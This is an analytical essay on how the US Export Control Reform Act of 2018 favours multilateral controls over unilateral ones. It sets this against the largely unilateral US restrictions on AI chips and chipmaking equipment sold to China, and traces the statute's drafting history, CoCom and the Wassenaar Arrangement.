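# The Export Control Reform Act's preference for multilateral controls and the unilateral US restrictions on AI chips

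## Export controls, the 2018 Act and the chip rules in outline

An export control is a government rule that limits what may leave the country, where it may go and who may receive it. Most export controls require sellers to apply for a licence rather than ban exports outright. An export licence permits the seller to send a given item to a given recipient for a given purpose, and officials may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The main US statute on the export of goods with civilian uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA, or the Act). In it, Congress favoured controls that several countries apply together and urged caution about controls that the United States applies alone to goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. From October 2022 the United States nevertheless restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and the machines that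 make them, acting largely alone.

### Licences, lists and the agency that runs them

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Act's opening definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. An item is "dual-use" if it has civilian applications and also applications in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. For example, a processor that can run both weather forecasts and warhead simulations is dual-use. The design file for that processor is also dual-use, because an "item" may be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

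"Export" has a wider meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. A US firm exports when it ships a chip abroad, and also when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as a visiting engineer in California. The Act also covers goods after they leave the country. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a dealer in Singapore sends a controlled US chip to Shenzhen, or a data centre in Malaysia transfers one to a new owner within the country, the transaction may still need a US licence.

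Several departments share export licensing, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The Department of State licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions-based restrictions, and the Department of Commerce licenses dual-use items and some defence articles. The Department of Defense helps evaluate applications that the others refer to it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use exports. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which exports need a licence, and maintains the Commerce Control List, the technical catalogue at the centre of those rules.

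In outline, an exporter applying the EAR first compares its product with the control list, where each entry has a code, a technical description (often with numerical thresholds) and one or more reasons for control. These reasons include national security and "regional stability", the ground BIS used for the 2022 chip controls. The exporter then looks up the destination, since the same reason can trigger a licence requirement for China but not for Canada, and checks whether an exception applies. It must also check who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do, because BIS keeps a blacklist of foreign organisations, the Entity List, and restricts certain end uses. A sale can therefore need a licence even if the product is not on the control list.

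For a long time this system had no permanent export control statute. Congress enacted its first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949, and the laws that followed had expiry dates. The last of them, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed for good in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. ECRA repealed the 1979 law and has no expiry date. Fergusson and colleagues link its passage to congressional concern about trade in dual-use technology and foreign investment in sensitive industries.

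### Why governments coordinate, and the four regimes

Refusing an export licence keeps a product from a buyer only if nobody else will sell a comparable one. If a foreign supplier makes the sale instead, which is known as backfilling, the buyer still gets the goods and the refusing country's firms lose the revenue. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) traces Congress's attention to both problems. Just after the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some, so it could control them alone with little risk. That advantage shrank as other countries built up their industries, and by 1969 Congress had begun requiring presidents to consider whether foreign suppliers could provide a product before controlling its export.

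During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal and largely secret body that directed its controls at the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. Its members dissolved it in 1994. Coordination now runs mainly through four standing regimes, none of which targets a particular country:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, together with dual-use goods that could help a state build a nuclear explosive.
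- The Australia Group covers the chemicals, pathogens, toxins and production equipment from which a state could make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, drones and other unmanned systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, with their components and technology.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, electronics among them.

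Each regime keeps lists that its members implement through their national laws. Wassenaar matters most for chips, but it is not well suited to controlling them because compliance with its lists is voluntary and Russia is a member.

### AI chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, carrying an integrated circuit, which is a network of microscopic switches called transistors. The most advanced processors have tens of billions of them. In export law, an AI chip is a processor powerful enough at training or running AI models to exceed the thresholds on the US control list. The American companies Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices design the best-known ones. The newest US rules refer to these chips as "SI", or Super Intelligence, semiconductors, because a presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term.

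Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that a factory, or "fab", uses to turn a design into a chip. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, describes how the fab coats a thin wafer of semiconductor, exposes it to ultraviolet light to transfer a pattern, and etches the pattern to form transistors. The full process can take thousands of steps over two months, after which the manufacturer slices the wafer into chips, then tests and packages them. A fab costs billions of dollars, and a single machine can cost more than a hundred million.

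These costs largely explain why so few countries make the equipment. A toolmaker has to spend heavily on research before it sells anything, and it can sell to only a small number of fabs, so the market for any one kind of machine rarely supports more than a few suppliers. Firms specialised early, and the survivors gained a lead. In the Netherlands, ASML dominates advanced lithography, the step that prints the pattern on the wafer, and ASM International makes machines for other stages. Tokyo Electron is the largest Japanese producer. The leading American firms are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. A fab needs tools from all three countries, and one country's machines cannot simply replace another's.

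When the controls began, the United States fabricated only 12 percent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced. Its strength lay in chip design, design software and equipment. This gave Washington leverage over production in other countries, because every high-end chip depended on some American technology and China had no domestic equivalent. However, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could in principle design American technology out of their machines and sell them to China, so the note treats the cooperation of those two governments as critical to the success of the US rules.

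### The restrictions since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licence requirements for sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. The Netherlands and Japan followed in part in 2023 with their own equipment controls. BIS has since widened the American rules several times, most recently in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The US has also loosened some controls. The same rule formally rescinds a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, and Washington allows one of Nvidia's older processors, the H200, into China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

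Congress now wants a larger say in these decisions. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists several competing proposals, including one to give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips and one to make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. According to Faisal, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach three such bills to the annual defence bill.

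### What "legitimate" can mean

The Act's preference for multilateral controls is qualified, which limits the difficulty it poses for the chip rules. In the statement of policy reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" "generally are less effective" in keeping those items from end users. The word "generally" leaves room for cases in which unilateral controls work as well as any other. Congress also wrote that their application "should be limited", which does not forbid them. The sentence on effectiveness concerns only items that are widely available from foreign sources, and whether an advanced AI chip or an etching machine fits that description is disputed.

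The remaining question is whether the chip controls, which are unilateral to varying degrees, are legitimate under a statute that prefers joint action but does not require it. People who argue about this often misunderstand one another, because "legitimate" can mean that a control is lawful, that it is faithful to the Act's design, or that the other countries it affects accept it.

A control is lawful under the Act if Congress gave the executive branch the authority to impose it and BIS exercised that authority as the statute requires. Conflict with a policy preference worded with "should" will not easily make a rule unlawful, though the preference may affect how a court reads the surrounding provisions.

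A rule can be lawful and still depart from the scheme Congress had in mind, in which the executive branch weighs the economic cost of a control, limits it to technologies that pose a serious threat, and tries to persuade other governments to adopt it too. The evidence of how closely a rule follows that scheme is mostly outside the statute, in whom US officials consulted, what allies adopted and how long they took. Results also matter, because Congress preferred multilateral controls in the belief that they worked better. A unilateral control that keeps chips from their intended users is therefore easier to reconcile with the scheme than one that only shifts the sale to a foreign competitor.

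Acceptance depends on other governments. China, the target, called the 2022 rules "technological bullying" and opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization two months after BIS announced them, as one would expect of any target. Objections from the Netherlands are more telling because the controls depend on Dutch cooperation, which the Dutch government has largely supplied. Although it criticised the US restrictions in 2023, in the same year it began to limit exports of ASML's more advanced equipment, and it has made those limits stricter on several occasions (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

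In November 2026, a dispute over one of the bills headed for the defence package showed the limit of that cooperation. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their equipment controls with those of the United States. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment unilaterally. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, as translated in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in a quarrel between the allies, but Stan, drawing on Reuters, reports much the same language and adds that Sjoerdsma said the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed. If Congress enacted the bill, the executive branch would have express statutory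 authority for the controls, but a government whose cooperation they depend on would still reject them.

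## What the Act says about acting alone and acting with others

Most of the 2018 Act's provisions on acting alone or with others are in three consecutive sections of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 4811 is a statement of policy in eleven numbered paragraphs. Section 4812 gives the President the power to control exports and attaches duties to that power. Section 4813 lists tasks for the Secretary of Commerce. Some sentences in these sections state a belief about how export controls work and impose no obligation. Others use "should", which lawyers ordinarily read as guidance, or "shall", which they ordinarily read as a duty. The table sorts the relevant clauses into these three groups.

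| Provision | Operative words | Kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 4811(1) | Use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" | Policy |
| 4811(3) | The effect on US leadership "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis" | Fact, then a command |
| 4811(4) | Security and foreign policy "require" US participation in multilateral bodies | Policy, worded as a necessity |
| 4811(5) | Controls "should be coordinated"; multilateral ones "are most effective" | Policy and fact |
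| 4811(6) | Unilateral controls "generally are less effective" for widely available items and "should be limited" | Fact and policy |
| 4811(10) | The President "should have a regular and robust process" to identify new technologies | Policy |
| 4811(11) | Authority "may be exercised only in furtherance of all of the objectives" | Command, worded as a limit |
| 4812(b)(3) | The President shall "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" | Command |
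| 4813(a)(6) | The Secretary shall "establish a process" for assessing foreign supply | Command |

Section 4811 is headed "Statement of policy", and its opening line describes everything below it as "the policy of the United States". A government lawyer could therefore argue that even the "must" in paragraph (3) is only a strongly worded policy. That argument is much harder to make about sections 4812 and 4813.

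### Coordination with other governments

Paragraph (4) contains the strongest language on cooperation. Congress declared that national security and foreign policy require the United States to take part in multilateral export control bodies and agreements, and to "take all the necessary steps to secure the adoption and consistent enforcement" of controls by other governments. Those controls should be consistent with US policy, but the paragraph does not require the United States to adjust its own controls to match theirs. It also refers to the governments of "such countries" without having mentioned any countries. Presumably Congress meant the members of the multilateral bodies, which would leave out a supplier country that belongs to none of them.

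In paragraph (5), Congress advises that export controls "should be coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes". Because Congress wrote "coordinated with" and not "agreed in", officials could propose a new entry for a regime's list, copy the wording of an existing entry into US rules, or simply tell the other members what the United States intends to do. The paragraph sets no order, so officials may coordinate after imposing a control. Congress also states that multilateral controls "are most effective", without the "generally" it used of unilateral controls in paragraph (6), but a unilateral control can be less effective than a multilateral one and still work.

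Under the same paragraph, controls should focus on core technologies capable of posing a serious threat. Grammatically, this advice applies only to multilateral controls, which would be odd, because unilateral controls need a narrow focus at least as much. Paragraph (2)(G), however, applies the same test to national security controls in general.

Section 4812(b)(3) turns the preference for cooperation into a duty. When exercising authority under the Act, the President must seek other governments' help in setting up control systems "consistent, to the extent possible, with the controls imposed under subsection (a)". Subsection (a) is the President's own power to control exports, so US controls are the pattern that other governments are to follow. BIS could impose a licence requirement before US diplomats asked Japan for a matching one without breaching the clause. "Imposed" could also be read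 without reference to time, as covering controls the United States has or is about to have, in which case earlier talks would satisfy the clause as well. Neither reading requires the President to get another government's agreement before acting.

A President who imposed a unilateral control and never asked another government to match it would still have ignored a duty, because the Act says "shall". But Congress set no deadline for asking, and it did not specify how hard the President must try or what happens if the other governments refuse.

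Paragraph (10) goes further towards independent action by recommending that US agencies identify critical technologies themselves, with help from industry and universities, and regulate their release to foreigners "as warranted". This work "should be in addition to traditional efforts" to update the regimes' lists. The United States can therefore introduce a new control without waiting for a regime to list the technology. Paragraph (10) does not settle whether the United States must then propose the control to the regimes, though section 1758 of the Act sets out a separate procedure for emerging and foundational technologies.

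### Controls that the United States imposes alone

The two sentences of paragraph (6) differ in scope. The first makes a claim about effectiveness that covers only widely available items, and effectiveness there means only keeping end users from obtaining them. That claim has little bearing on a control meant to keep American firms from supplying an abusive government, regardless of what that government buys elsewhere. The advice in the second sentence covers every unilateral control, including one on an item that nobody else makes, so officials cannot set the whole paragraph aside by showing that an item has no foreign source.

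The wording of that advice is awkward. Congress wrote that the use of unilateral controls should be "limited for purposes of protecting specific" US interests in national security and foreign policy. The natural reading is "limited to", meaning that the United States may act alone, but only to protect a specific interest. The sentence could also mean that the United States should hold back from unilateral controls because restraint itself protects its interests. But general restraint would protect US interests in general, so under that reading the word "specific" would serve no purpose.

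Paragraph (6) is most naturally read as both permitting and limiting unilateral controls. Much depends on what counts as a "specific" interest, which Congress did not define. Preventing a particular military laboratory from simulating nuclear explosions is plainly a specific interest, but keeping a rival country behind in computing as a whole is less clearly one.

Paragraph (11) looks like the firmest limit in section 4811, because it allows the President to use the Act's authority only in furtherance of "all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Those objectives range from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to helping NATO forces operate together. If each control had to advance every objective, hardly any would be allowed. A licence requirement for uranium centrifuge parts, for example, does not help NATO forces operate together. A more workable reading is that the President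 must pursue the objectives together across the whole system of controls. It is also unclear whether a statement of fact, such as the one about unilateral controls, is an "objective" at all. A company challenging a chip rule under paragraph (11) would have to overcome both difficulties.

### Economic cost and foreign supply

Paragraphs (1) and (3) and section 4813(a)(6) matter most when the United States acts alone and foreign suppliers can sell what US companies no longer can, though none of these provisions mentions allies.

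Under paragraph (1), it is US policy to use export controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary for three purposes. These are to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security; to further US foreign policy significantly; and to meet declared international obligations. Officials could give the economy full consideration, predict heavy losses for US firms and still impose the control. The paragraph does not require them to publish their reasoning. The word "necessary" may be stricter. If a foreign army can buy the same item from someone else, it is hard to see why stopping the American sale is necessary to keep the item out of its hands.

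Paragraph (3) states that national security depends on US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, which in turn depends on firms that can compete in world markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership and must apply the results when they impose new ones. Congress did not specify a period over which to judge the effect, and the choice of period can change the answer. A chip designer that loses its Chinese customers has less money for research next year. If it keeps those customers, and they learn enough from its products to build their own, it may lose its lead in ten years. Both outcomes harm US leadership, and the paragraph gives no rule for choosing between them.

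Section 4813(a)(6), as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to set up a process for determining whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled US item, and whether enough of it is available to make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective. It does not require the Secretary to run an assessment before imposing a control, or to lift a control found to be ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the Act does not explain what the mechanism is. It could mean removing the control or granting licences more freely. It could equally mean asking the foreign supplier's government to impose its own control, which would connect this clause with the duty to seek cooperation.

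### Three imagined controls

Suppose the United States requires a licence to sell handcuffs to a country whose police abuse detainees. Factories all over the world make handcuffs, so the warning in paragraph (6) applies directly, and an assessment under section 4813(a)(6) would almost certainly find that foreign handcuffs are good enough and plentiful. If the aim is to keep handcuffs from the police, the control will fail, and officials would struggle to call it necessary under paragraph (1).

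If the aim is to keep American goods from abusers, the control can succeed even though the police buy elsewhere. Protecting human rights is among the purposes listed in section 4811, and refusing to equip a particular police force is the sort of specific foreign policy interest that paragraph (6) allows. The lost sales would be too small to threaten US technological leadership. BIS already controls some police equipment on similar grounds. Kevin Wolf, who ran dual-use export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, gave fingerprint equipment as an example at a March 2018 hearing (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Modernizing Export Controls*, 2018).

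While only American firms can make a new kind of laser, a US control on it is as effective as a multilateral one would be. The factual claim in paragraph (6) does not apply, and officials making an assessment would find no comparable foreign item. The President would still need a specific interest to protect, and officials would still have to consider the economic effects.

The greater difficulty comes later, because the control gives foreign firms a reason to develop their own laser. In testimony to Congress in December 2017, Wolf (2017) argued that in the long run controls of this kind hurt only the industry of the country that imposes them and do not deny the technology to its target, although unilateral controls can be effective in the short term. Officials should be able to learn from the continuing evaluation in paragraph (3) when the harm to US industry begins to outweigh the control's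 benefits. Section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to try to persuade other governments to adopt the same control. If that effort has succeeded by then, foreign firms will have less to gain by entering the market.

The hardest case is a good made only in the United States and one allied country, as is roughly true of some chipmaking equipment. A single foreign source hardly makes the good "widely available", so the warning in paragraph (6) may not apply. Section 4813(a)(6), however, requires the Secretary to set up a process for assessing the quality and quantity of foreign supply, with no minimum number of suppliers. One ally with spare factory capacity could make the US control ineffective. An official who looked only at paragraph (6) might therefore miss an obstacle that the assessment would reveal.

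For this good, the clauses on cooperation matter most, because one government's agreement would close the gap. If the ally adopts a matching control by private arrangement, the two governments gain the effectiveness that Congress associated with multilateral controls. But they have acted outside the regimes, and the Act defines neither "multilateral" nor "unilateral". If the ally refuses, the President has complied with section 4812(b)(3) by making a serious attempt, and none of the cooperation clauses requires the President to withdraw the control.

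### The earlier statutes

The 2018 Act refers to coordination more often than its predecessors did, but its limits on unilateral controls are much weaker than those in the 1979 Act. The 1949 Act did not mention coordination with other countries, and the 1969 Act added the duty, recorded by Casey, to consider foreign supply. The 1979 Act, as amended in 1988, barred most unilateral national security controls on items available abroad. Foreign availability could therefore end a control, whereas under the 2018 Act it leads only to an undefined mechanism.

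The 1988 rule dates from the CoCom period, when the United States could usually hope for its allies' agreement. Mario Mancuso, a former head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2018 that those allies had largely shared the American view of the threat and had not competed with the United States economically, but were now competitors as well. A bar on unilateral controls does little harm and pushes officials to negotiate when allies agree on the danger, but when they disagree, it lets one foreign supplier decide whether the United States can act. This is a reasonable argument for a softer rule, but no member of Congress made it at the hearing.

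### How Congress arrived at the 2018 wording

The first version of the bill already took the softer approach. Edward Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in February 2018 as H.R. 5040, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018). It stated that unilateral controls on widely available items were generally less effective, but its policy section did not limit the use of such controls, even with a "should". The hard limits of the 1979 Act were therefore dropped before the bill became public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *H.R. 5040 -- Export Control Reform Act of 2018 Section-By-Section* (2018) says in a single sentence that the policy section describes the purposes of US export controls, and gives no reason for the omission.

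At the March hearing, Royce described the 1979 Act as a law designed for trade with the Soviet bloc that Congress had never comprehensively updated, and Engel complained that it was full of outdated provisions. Neither mentioned its limits on unilateral controls, though Royce said the new bill would use such controls "where necessary" while improving coordination with allies. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, came closest to giving the reasoning behind the old limits. He said that when the United States refuses to sell something, the buyer goes elsewhere and strengthens the industry of another country, which might also sell to worse customers.

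The bill's purpose may explain the omission. In the same month, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018) judged that the bill was mainly meant to keep emerging technologies from US adversaries, China above all. Such technologies are often too new to be on any regime's list, so sponsors who wanted to control them quickly had reason to avoid a ban on acting alone. This explanation is incomplete, because the old bar protected items already available abroad, and really new technologies seldom are. The sponsors may simply have started afresh, since the 1979 limits had lapsed with the rest of that Act in 2001.

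*Modernizing Export Controls*, Wolf's (2018) written testimony for the hearing, gave the fullest account of how unilateral and multilateral controls might fit into one system. Wolf called the bill's policy section "perfect". He also described a tool that he and his colleagues had added to the export regulations in 2012, which let BIS control an unlisted technology immediately, without waiting for public comment or for consensus in the regimes, so long as the United States eventually submitted the technology to the regimes for multilateral control. He considered this "a short-term fix" on the way to a multilateral control, because he thought the best controls are those that industry has helped to draft and that allies also apply. The policy section that Congress enacted has no equivalent condition. Its paragraphs (6) and (10) do not make a unilateral control temporary or require the United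 States to submit it to a regime.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by voice vote in April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2018). It kept the wording on multilateral and unilateral controls unchanged. Members who spoke about the bill raised biotechnology, investor visas and the defence industrial base.

The export provisions then moved into H.R. 5841, a bill mainly about the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds. The House Financial Services Committee's report, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), accompanied the committee's own version of the bill. The House voted on a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5841* (2018), which replaced everything after the bill's opening words. The version that passed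 on 26 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), differed from the committee's version on several of the points that matter here.

| Subject | H.R. 5040, February | Committee text, April | House text, June | Act, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with the regimes | "Fully coordinated" | "Fully coordinated" | "Coordinated" | "Coordinated" |
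| Limit on unilateral controls | None | None | "Should be limited" | "Should be limited" |
| "Full consideration" of the economy | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Other governments' cooperation | An aim of US controls | An aim of US controls | The President shall "secure" it | The President shall "seek to secure" it |
| Who may request an assessment of foreign supply | The Secretary or a licence applicant | A licence applicant | Not stated | Not stated |
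| Mechanism to address foreign supply | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

In June the House gave officials more freedom to depart from the regimes by deleting "fully", but it also urged them to use that freedom sparingly by adding paragraph (1) and the second sentence of paragraph (6). The added duty to consider the economy before acting is compatible with Wolf's position. Although he had told the committee that he did not believe in balancing national security against economic concerns, he also wanted controls narrow enough to avoid needless economic damage, because he thought such damage weakened the defence industry.

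Both earlier versions would have let a company applying for a licence ask for an assessment of whether foreign suppliers already sold the same item. In the June text, the House removed the reference to applicants and left the Secretary to decide who may start the process.

The June text also had the strictest requirement on cooperation. In the February and April versions, the President was to impose controls to achieve a list of objectives, one of which was securing other governments' cooperation. The House made this a separate duty by writing that the President "shall" secure that cooperation. This would have been difficult to obey, because the President does not control whether the Netherlands or Japan cooperates.

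The final changes came in the annual defence bill. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that the Senate had attached its own foreign investment measure to that bill and passed it on 18 June, eight days before the House passed H.R. 5841 separately. By the time the combined legislation became law on 13 August, negotiators had weakened the duty to secure cooperation to a duty to "seek to secure" it.

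The list in section 4814 of the Act also omits a check on the agencies that was in the version passed by the U.S. House of Representatives. The House version provided for periodic independent evaluations, including by the departments' inspectors general, of how effectively officials were carrying out the statement of policy. The results were to go to the President and Congress, and officials were to make sure the agencies adopted the recommended improvements.

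## Multilateral, plurilateral and unilateral controls, and how Wassenaar decides

Congress stated its preference for multilateral controls without defining "multilateral." People who work on export controls now divide them into three kinds. A control is unilateral if one country imposes it and no other has a matching one. It is plurilateral if a chosen group of countries coordinates it, with or without a standing institution. It is multilateral if the members of one of the four standing regimes have agreed on it, since those regimes are open in principle to any state that meets their conditions.

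These meanings are fairly new. Casey points out that in ordinary English, "multilateral" covers anything involving more than two parties. After the Cold War, scholars of international relations began to reserve it for institutions with general rules and open membership. Some commentators borrowed "plurilateral" from World Trade Organization negotiations to describe smaller, more selective groups.

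### Where the borders lie

A plurilateral control can have more participants than a multilateral regime. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 37 countries committed to controls on Russia and Belarus much like those of the United States. The Missile Technology Control Regime, one of the four multilateral regimes, had 35 members at the end of 2023, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. In specialists' usage, the coalition against Russia is plurilateral because it brought like-minded governments together against two named countries and created no institution that others could apply to join. The White House called it multilateral, using the word in its everyday sense.

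A rule can also be partly plurilateral and partly unilateral. The US rule of October 2022 covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and within six months the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced controls on some of the same equipment. Once those took effect, the US equipment controls were plurilateral where the three countries' rules overlapped and unilateral elsewhere.

An export control consists of a list of items and a policy on which sales to permit. Governments can agree on the list while disagreeing about the sales, so a country may apply a unilateral licensing policy to a multilateral list. For example, if the United States refuses every licence to send a certain laser to China, but another country that lists the same laser grants them, the Chinese buyer can still get the laser from that country.

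### A three-country understanding under the Act

The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* contains fourteen definitions, but none for "multilateral export control regime". Congress still used that phrase in paragraph (2)(E) of the policy statement, according to which one purpose of export controls is to carry out commitments under "international agreements and arrangements, including multilateral export control regimes".

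An understanding among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would be hard to call a regime. Paragraph (5) refers to "the multilateral export control regimes" as a known set, which in 2018 meant the four standing bodies. A private understanding among three governments has no public founding text and no procedure for admitting a fourth. It could still be an "arrangement" under paragraph (2)(E), because Congress wrote "including", which leaves room for other kinds of arrangements.

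Paragraph (5) says multilateral controls are "most effective" but does not mention regimes. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and the dictionary meaning of "multilateral" covers a control shared by three countries, though not one shared by two. This reading is supported by the reason for the preference, which is that joint controls leave the buyer with fewer other suppliers. Three governments with nearly all the makers of a machine in their countries can achieve that more surely than 42 governments, most of which have none.

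Wolf also takes the broader view in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from testimony to a Senate committee in February 2023. Wolf cites the Act's policy statement as a reason to seek matching controls from allies, whether the items are on a regime's list or one the allies draw up themselves. Two facts support the narrower reading. Congress put the sentence directly after one about the regimes, and by 2018 specialists had been using "multilateral" in the narrow sense for years. But in export control the word had earlier described a closed group.

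### CoCom, a closed club

That club was CoCom, which specialists would now call plurilateral, although its full name contained the word "multilateral". By 1949, Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb had alarmed British and French officials, who led negotiations with other European governments on a common list of restricted goods. According to Casey, American officials wanted Britain and France to lead because they thought the effort would be more likely to succeed. Nine governments, including the Dutch, had agreed on lists by January 1950. Japan joined later, and membership never exceeded 17.

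CoCom had no treaty and no means of enforcement. Its members agreed on lists by consensus and applied them through their own laws. They never published the lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing national controls. Secrecy protected European governments from critics at home and from Soviet retaliation. The US government disclosed the committee's existence only in 1953, after members of Congress complained that the allies were not doing enough.

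Each CoCom member could veto the others' sales of highly controlled items to communist countries, because such sales needed a "general exception", which required unanimous consent. Its partners noticed that the United States both requested and blocked more of these exceptions than any other member. Under CoCom's rule against undercutting, no member could license a sale that another had refused, so a government could give up a sale without worrying that another member would take it.

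Members still disagreed about the purpose of the controls. American officials often favoured a near-total embargo to slow the whole Soviet economy, and US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. The European members, which depended more on trade with the East, accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War. By the mid-1950s they were pressing to loosen it, and for most of the next forty years CoCom restricted only goods with a clear military purpose. Today's allies have a similar disagreement over whether to limit China's military or its whole computing industry, but they have no standing committee in which to settle it.

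### How a Wassenaar control comes about

Wassenaar's members write common lists, as CoCom's did, but they have no say over one another's exports.

A new entry starts as a proposal from one or more governments. In 2013, for example, Britain and France successfully proposed controls on technology for breaking into computers and technology for monitoring internet traffic. A proposal goes to the Experts Group, which the WTO describes as the body that deals with the lists of controlled items. The group prepares recommendations for the plenary, a meeting of all the members normally held each December. The plenary decides by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other weapons risks. A single member can therefore keep an item off the list by refusing to agree.

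A change agreed at the plenary binds exporters only once their government has written it into its own rules. The EU uses the Wassenaar dual-use list as a basis for its common list, which covers all its member states, while in the United States BIS amends the Commerce Control List. This can take years. After the 2013 decision, critics warned that the new entries could cripple legitimate computer security research. The United States negotiated changes to the wording in 2016 and 2017, and BIS published its rule in October 2021.

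Once an item is on the national lists, members must check exports of it, but each decides for itself which sales to license. Members report certain exports and refusals to one another. Wassenaar has no rule against undercutting, which means approving a sale that another member has refused. By Casey's account, a government need only consult the member that refused before approving the sale.

### Why the members name no target

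The governments that founded Wassenaar wanted the former Soviet states to join. Many US allies had come to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and they could hardly invite Russia into an organisation directed against it. The founding documents therefore state that the arrangement is not "directed against any state or group of states" and will not impede "bona fide civil transactions". Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, says in *General Debate Statement* that its purpose is to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers and so prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms.

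In practice, the founders had targets in mind. Lynn Davis, the senior State Department official for arms control, said in 1996 that every member had a national policy against sending arms and sensitive technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States had insisted on this. Wassenaar can therefore work against particular countries without formally naming them, provided all its members already distrust them, but its 42 members have no such agreement about China.

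### Why Wassenaar could not carry the chip controls

Russia's membership was the most obvious obstacle. A US proposal to list AI chips in 2022 would have needed Russia's consent while the United States and its allies were trying to cut Russia off from advanced technology.

Timing was also a problem. Because of the pandemic, Wassenaar's members had not met in plenary since 2019, and their next meeting opened on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after BIS announced the chip rule. Even in an ordinary year, a proposal that misses the December meeting usually has to wait for the next one. Wolf (2021) had already described the dilemma in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Unilateral controls are quick but usually fail in the end, while multilateral controls work but are slow, or impossible if their purpose is not the traditional one of limiting the spread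 of weapons, as Wolf thought was the case for most controls aimed at China.

The chip rule had a different purpose from Wassenaar's. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim concerns the US position relative to another country, whereas Wassenaar's members ask whether an item contributes to dangerous military capabilities, whoever buys it. It is hard to apply that test to a powerful chip in a commercial data centre, though supporters of the US rule could argue that such chips also help to design weapons, and BIS cited weapons development among its reasons. Wolf notes that the rule also went several stages further back in the supply chain than export controls usually go. It covered the chips, the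 machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the Americans who help to run and repair them. Wassenaar's lists cover goods, software and technology, so controls on people's services fall outside them.

Neither China nor Taiwan is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although the most advanced chips are made largely in Taiwan. Governments outside the arrangement can copy its lists, and its secretariat encourages them to, but they take no part in agreeing on them.

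Removing Russia would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Even if the remaining 41 members had listed both AI chips and the machines that make them, the Netherlands could still have licensed every sale of lithography equipment to China, and Japan every sale of etching tools. The United States needed those governments to refuse licences, which Wassenaar's members have never promised one another to do.

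### What the members have adopted since 2022

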